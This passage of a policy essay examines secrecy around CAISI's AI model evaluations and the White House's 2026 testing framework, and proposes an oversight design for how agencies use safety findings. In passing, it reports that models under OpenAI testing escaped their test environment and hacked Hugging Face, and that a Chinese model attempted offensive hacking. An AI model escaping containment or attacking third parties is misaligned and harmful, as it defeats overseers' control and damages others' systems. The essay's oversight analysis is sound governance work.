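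Budd wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters, again citing The Information, reports that in about April the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISI, so they may have been responsible for the decision Budd was asking them to reverse. Neither man's office has an inspector general, because the White House has none. If one of them told CAISI to keep quiet about a finding, or to send it to the NSA, the Commerce Department's inspector general could question CAISI's staff but would have no authority over the man who gave the instruction.

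The halt was only partial. In August, Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). But he also quoted a July evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. They found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Partners can evidently still make some of CAISI's work public, as Scale AI did with its chemistry test.

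No full explanation has followed. In November the White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI from the Associated Press, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

There are good security reasons for withholding some evaluations. A detailed report could tell a foreign spy which unreleased model is most worth stealing. Campus Technology points out that publishing offensive tests in detail could help attackers measure and improve their own systems. These reasons apply to the tasks, commands and exploits, but hardly to an overall score, and even less to an evaluation of a DeepSeek model that China's agencies can download and test themselves.

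Misuse is also harder to notice when evaluations are not published, because outsiders may not know that the tests took place. When CAISI published an evaluation, a journalist could ask which other agencies had seen the full records.

### The debate over the August framework

On 3 August 2026, as the White House finished its framework for testing models before release, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked for an explanation. According to Campus Technology, they wanted to know how officials would decide that a model was a security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

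The questions Campus Technology lists are sensible, but they don't cover what agencies may do with a model or a finding once they have it. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published the letter, which went to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross, none of whom runs the NSA. There appears to have been no public reply.

The next day, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House didn't plan to release the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participating companies would get the details, so researchers, policymakers and allied governments would have to guess at them. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret,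 voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini couldn't tell whether officials wanted secrecy for national security or to avoid outside criticism.

The security argument against publishing the framework is weaker than the one against publishing CAISI's evaluations. The order classifies the benchmark, not the framework, and a rule on who may use a model and for what purpose contains no attack method. Publication might show a foreign agency which office stores the models or how long they stay there, but officials could remove those details and release the rest.

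Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed freedom of information requests about the framework with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group said it was seeking only the framework's text, the participants' identities and the terms of access, not the classified benchmark. It argued that Congress can't properly oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides also reached an agreement that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

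The group contrasted this with OpenAI's handling of a July incident in which models it was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluation groups, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of what the models had done. OpenAI invited the two groups voluntarily, and a company can decline to do so next time. Still, the reports show that investigators can publish a detailed account of a serious hacking incident within about six weeks.

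A congressional committee could subpoena the framework, but usually only if its majority agrees. In a letter to Kratsios about a different programme, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) acknowledged that, as the minority, they couldn't compel him to testify. The administration could resist a subpoena, and a court fight over it can last for years.

### A minimum oversight design

An oversight system for safety findings would need at least six parts, because each would miss breaches that another might reveal.

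| Part | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A written purpose limit | Nothing by itself, but it settles whether a use was a breach | Uses that the wording doesn't cover |
| Access logs | An operational unit opening a report or model | Misuse from memory, or by someone with permission to read the material |
| A named inspector general with a duty to report | Operations that match a developer's finding, and gaps in the logs | Operations the agency conceals, and inquiries the defense secretary blocks |
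| Notice to developers of any new use | An official decision to widen the permitted uses | Uses that nobody approved |
| Yearly public counts | A sudden rise in recipients, new uses or confirmed breaches | Individual cases, and hacking that staff record as "evaluation" |
| A protected channel for testing staff | Use from memory, mislabelled work and improper orders | Breaches known only to people who approve of them |

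The purpose limit should be in a statute or a presidential directive as well as in the agreement. Inspectors general mostly look for violations of laws, orders and policies, and a breach of a non-binding memorandum might not count as one. The limit should also explicitly cover Cyber Command.

An inspector who checks a small random sample of the access logs will probably miss rare misuse. If staff open findings 2,000 times in a year and five of those openings are improper, a random check of 100 has only about a 23% chance of including an improper one. Checking 1,000 raises the chance to about 97%. It would take less work to have software flag every opening by someone outside the named offices and use random checks only for people in those offices.

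Logs don't record how people use what they know, so the inspector should also work backwards from operations. Each year the inspector could take a sample of the flaws that operational units had used and look for matching reports from developers. If a report came first and the agency had no dated record of finding the flaw itself, its staff would have to explain where they got it. This is the best check on derivative use, but agencies would resist it most because the inspector's team would see some of their most secret work. Inspectors general already employ people with the necessary clearances, so the team could be very small.

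The Defense Department's inspector general is the natural choice to lead oversight, and the Commerce Department's inspector general should check what leaves CAISI. They should report any breach to the intelligence, armed services, science and commerce committees within 30 days. If the president dismissed the lead inspector, the deputy should have to send the committees a list of open inquiries the same week. This wouldn't keep the inquiries open, but it would let members ask about them.

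Notice to developers could go through one cleared employee at each company. An agency might need to delay notice during an operation, so the rule should set a limit, such as 90 days, and require the inspector to approve any extension. The yearly counts should give combined totals for all developers, covering findings received, offices with access, new uses approved and breaches confirmed. Unlike company transparency reports, these counts would come from people who could see what agencies did with the material.

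Testing staff are the most likely to recognise a developer's method in someone else's work, but they currently have reason to keep quiet. The two former officials who described CAISI's new reporting line to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. Health agencies offer a partial model. In 2022 GAO auditors recommended that those agencies write procedures for reporting political interference and train staff to use them. CAISI could do the same, and also cover breaches of a purpose limit. Because its testers may handle classified material, the procedure should name a cleared person in the inspector general's office to whom they can legally report. Developers' own engineers, including any who work inside the NSA, should also be able to use the procedure.

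A developer could secure the purpose limit, the logs and the notice in a contract. The public counts and the inspector's duty to report would need at least an agency policy, which a later official could cancel. Only Congress can make them permanent, and it could do so in a few paragraphs of the annual defence or intelligence bill.
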